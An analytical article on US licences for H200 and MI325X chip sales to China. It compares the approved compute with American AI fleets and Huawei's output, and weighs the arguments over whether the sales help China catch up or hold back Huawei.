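The chips held in Hong Kong would be of little use there, because the territory does not have enough data centres to run them. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, a server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need about 750 megawatts. Hong Kong's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts in total, and a new cluster meant to relieve the shortage will not open until 2029.

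Delivering every approved chip would give China about as much additional computing power as it gets from Huawei this year. It would also raise the legal stock in China at the end of 2026 by nearly half, from about 2.2 million H100e. For the United States, that amount is about three weeks of new supply at the early 2026 rate.

The requested chips would match or exceed everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI were using at the end of 2025. However, ByteDance and Alibaba wanted more than 1.1 million of them for data centres in Southeast Asia. The other 2.3 million would add about 2.4 to 3.0 million H100e in China, nearly doubling what the country had in mid-2026 and reducing the American lead to about four to one. This is the least realistic case, because Nvidia would have had to make many more H200s than it had in stock.

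### One buyer against one developer

Even if every approved chip arrived, no known Chinese buyer would get more than a fifth of the total. The next table shows what one company could do with the 10,000 H200s that several companies have received, with a full Nvidia licence, or with licences from both makers, which ByteDance and Tencent hold. The training times assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

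| | 10,000 H200s | 75,000 H200s | 75,000 H200s and 75,000 MI325Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 10,000 | 75,000 | 174,000 |
| Share of OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 0.6% | 4% | 10% |
| Share of Anthropic's fleet, end of 2025 | 0.8% | 6% | 15% |
| Share of SpaceXAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 2% | 12% | 28% |
| Time for a run the size of GPT-4's | 47 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| Time for a run the size of Grok 4's | 4 years | 195 days | 84 days |

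Tom's Hardware likewise compares 10,000 H200s to the clusters behind the GPT-4 generation of models. A cluster of that size is useful to a Chinese developer, since Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took less computation than GPT-4. But it is much smaller than the clusters used for current American runs. OpenAI's cluster for GPT-6 Astra had at least 253,000 H100e if its chips were GB200s, so even 75,000 H200s would be at most 30% of it.

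The times in the last column are optimistic because Nvidia and AMD chips are hard to combine in one training run. ByteDance would more likely have two separate clusters. The AMD cluster, with 99,000 H100e, would need about 148 days for a run the size of Grok 4's.

Buyers would add the licensed chips to those they already have. In its June 2026 data, Epoch AI put Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, near Beijing, at about 130,000 H100e. If Alibaba installed its 75,000 licensed H200s there, the site would have about 205,000 H100e, a size Colossus 1 reached in February 2025.

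A national total is a poor guide to the largest model a country can train, because a training run can use only the chips that one developer controls and has connected. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascends Huawei planned to make that year could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for about 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's. They still doubted that a developer could train a leading model on the chips, because dozens of developers were sharing the supply, much of it went to inference, and large clusters of Huawei chips had achieved low utilisation.

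How the chips are split among companies matters much less for inference than for training, because ten companies with 75,000 chips each can serve about as many people as one company with 750,000.

American computing power is also divided among competitors, but into much larger pieces. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million H100e, or 28% of the five developers' combined total. That is more computing power than all the approved Chinese licences cover together.

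### The date changes the answer

The largest American site has been doubling in size about every seven months, so a fixed number of chips soon equals a smaller fraction of it. The table compares the approved chips with the largest site on four dates.

| Date | Largest American site (H100e) | Approved chips as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2025, when Trump announced the sales | 388,000 | 2.5–2.7 |
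| May 2026, when BIS counted the approvals | 686,000 | 1.4–1.6 |
| December 2026 | 1,475,000 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 4,100,000 | 0.24–0.26 |

The approved chips would equal about 60% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI's 2026 budget suggests that its fleet will grow to about 4.4 to 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, and the approved chips would equal 14% to 24% of that.

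The same thing has happened to a forecast by McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In December 2025 McGuire considered a scenario in which Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split three million H200s equally. Each company could build a data centre with 750,000 H200s, nearly three times the size of Colossus 1, which McGuire took to be the largest at the time. A data centre of that size would now be half the size of Colossus 2.

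McGuire also assumed another 4.5 million H200s in 2027, which would bring each company to almost 1.9 million. That is close to the 2.0 to 2.3 million H100e at the largest American sites due to open late that year. China could therefore stay near the American record only if large deliveries continued every year, and a single batch of licences would lose most of its relative value within two years.

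### Memory instead of arithmetic

The H200 compares better with newer American chips on memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference than computing speed does. It has 40% of a GB300's 8-bit speed but 60% of its bandwidth, at 4.8 terabytes a second compared with 8. The MI325X also has high bandwidth, probably between the 5.3 terabytes a second of its predecessor, the MI300X, and the 6.5 that chips must stay below under the American rule.

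| Comparison | By arithmetic | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong stock, as a share of Colossus 2 | 41% | 62% |
| Approved chips, as a share of Colossus 2 | 66–72% | 94–112% |
| Hong Kong stock, as a share of Huawei's 2026 output | 68% | 75% |
| Approved chips, as a share of Huawei's 2026 output | 111–121% | 113–135% |

For inference, the approved chips could be about as useful as all of Colossus 2. The comparison with Huawei changes less, because only half of Huawei's 2026 chips have slow memory. The rest have either nearly as much memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as the H200 or more.

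Rated speed probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in training. A 910C has about 76% of an H100's peak speed, but DeepSeek found that it delivered only 60% of an H100's performance. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips fell short by the same proportion, they would total about 700,000 H100e, and the approved chips would provide 1.4 to 1.5 times as much computing power. That ratio may be too high, since the AMD chips among those approved may also deliver less than their rated speed.

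### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies were renting about 1.03 million H100e abroad in early 2026, almost the same amount as BIS approved for sale. If the November rule ended all of this renting and every approved chip arrived, their total would stay at about 3.1 million H100e. If the renting ended and only 50,000 licensed chips arrived, the total would drop to about 2.1 million.

Chinese companies can get better chips by renting abroad than by buying under licence. They can rent Blackwell chips in large clusters that are already running, but BIS licenses only older chips for sale in China. DayOne's campus in Malaysia, which ByteDance may be using, had about 280,000 H100e in January, compared with a total of 174,000 H100e covered by ByteDance's licences for Nvidia and AMD chips.

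Some companies are already giving up rented chips. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia B300s, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Congress also seems unlikely to want the rental route reopened. At a hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called Chinese developers' remote use of American chips in Southeast Asia unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

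Renting chips abroad therefore matters at least as much as licensing for China's position in 2027. If the United States approved every sale but cut off Chinese developers' access to foreign data centres, they could be left with older chips and no more computing power than before.

### Would sales let China catch up?

McGuire's main argument against the sales is that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. McGuire counts the imports together with China's own production, and uses the high end of public estimates for that production to avoid exaggerating the effect of the sales.

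Newer estimates make this argument look even stronger. Three million H200s plus Huawei's 2026 output would come to about 3.9 million H100e. Huawei might make about 1.8 million H100e in 2028, assuming it keeps producing large numbers of chips with slower memory. Even the approved chips plus Huawei's 2026 output would narrowly exceed that, at about 1.9 million H100e.

But China has received far fewer than three million H200s. BIS approved less than a third of that number, and Nvidia sold roughly 90,000 to 130,000, equal to five to eight weeks of Huawei's output. Money and supply would also have been obstacles to buying three million. Forkast puts Chinese orders for more than two million H200s at over $50 billion, and three million would have cost about $81 billion at the same price.

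McGuire also thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, since China needed any chips it could get. Beijing may still have been bargaining for better chips when it held back the H200s in Hong Kong. But it had already gained access to the H200, which is much faster than the H20, and it limited that chip too. A wish to protect Chinese chip makers explains this better than bargaining alone.

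Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that lawmakers and witnesses at a House hearing in January rejected the idea that China is close to overtaking the United States, but warned that H200 sales could speed up China's AI development and strengthen its military. Totals in H100e are a poor test of the military argument, because a weapons or surveillance project might need only a small share of the chips.

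Small deliveries can also matter to developers, who would use the H200s mainly for training. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as far more advanced than any competing Chinese chip. Ten thousand H200s would equal 1% of Huawei's output for the year, but they could give a company such as DeepSeek, which may have fewer than 30,000 H100e, a third more computing power and make its next model much easier to train.

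### Would sales hold back Huawei?

Supporters of the sales think American restrictions help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House when Trump approved H200 sales, has said America will have lost if Huawei's chips are everywhere in five years, as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). Jensen Huang told Congress in December 2026 that banning all sales would push China to expand its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

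Huang has a financial interest in the sales, since he has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes the sales and also has an interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. He argued in January that selling chips to China would help China's own chip industry, the opposite of what Huang expects.

Supporters are right that Chinese companies want to stay with Nvidia, as the size of their orders shows. A large supply of H200s would also have eased the shortage that is pushing developers onto Ascends and helping Huawei improve its software.

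However, the Chinese government does not plan to let in many of the chips. Officials were considering allowing fewer than 200,000 H200s. If all of them arrived this year, they would make up less than a fifth of the combined new supply from Huawei and licensed imports. The government has also barred foreign accelerators from state-funded data centres. Stewart Baker, a former US national security official, called it "a delusion" to think that H200 sales could keep China dependent on American chips.

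The sales are also unlikely to reduce Huawei's production in the next few years, because Huawei can already sell everything it makes. Tom's Hardware reports that in the leaked DeepSeek transcript, Liang puts Huawei's total capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, half of Epoch AI's estimate, and expects the shortage to last about three years.

Chinese buyers had also asked for far more chips than BIS approved, so a company that received some H200s would probably have kept buying Ascends too. Beijing could also have required it to do so. Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China* reported that officials had received proposals to make companies buy Chinese chips along with their H200s. Under such a requirement, H200 sales could have brought Huawei more customers.

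Sacks's worry about Huawei chips spreading around the world also looks premature. Huawei has shelved its plans for a global rollout because it cannot meet demand at home. McGuire argues that H200 sales could make it easier for China to export its own chips, since it could use the Nvidia chips at home and send some of its own abroad. That would take many more H200s than Nvidia has sold.

Competition from Nvidia could begin to affect Huawei's sales around 2028, when Huawei's memory shortage should have eased and its slow processors will matter more. Huawei hopes to make faster processors by stacking layers of circuits, but according to Epoch AI the first Ascend made that way is not due until 2030. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, so the United States would probably have to license something faster for sales to have much effect on Huawei by then.
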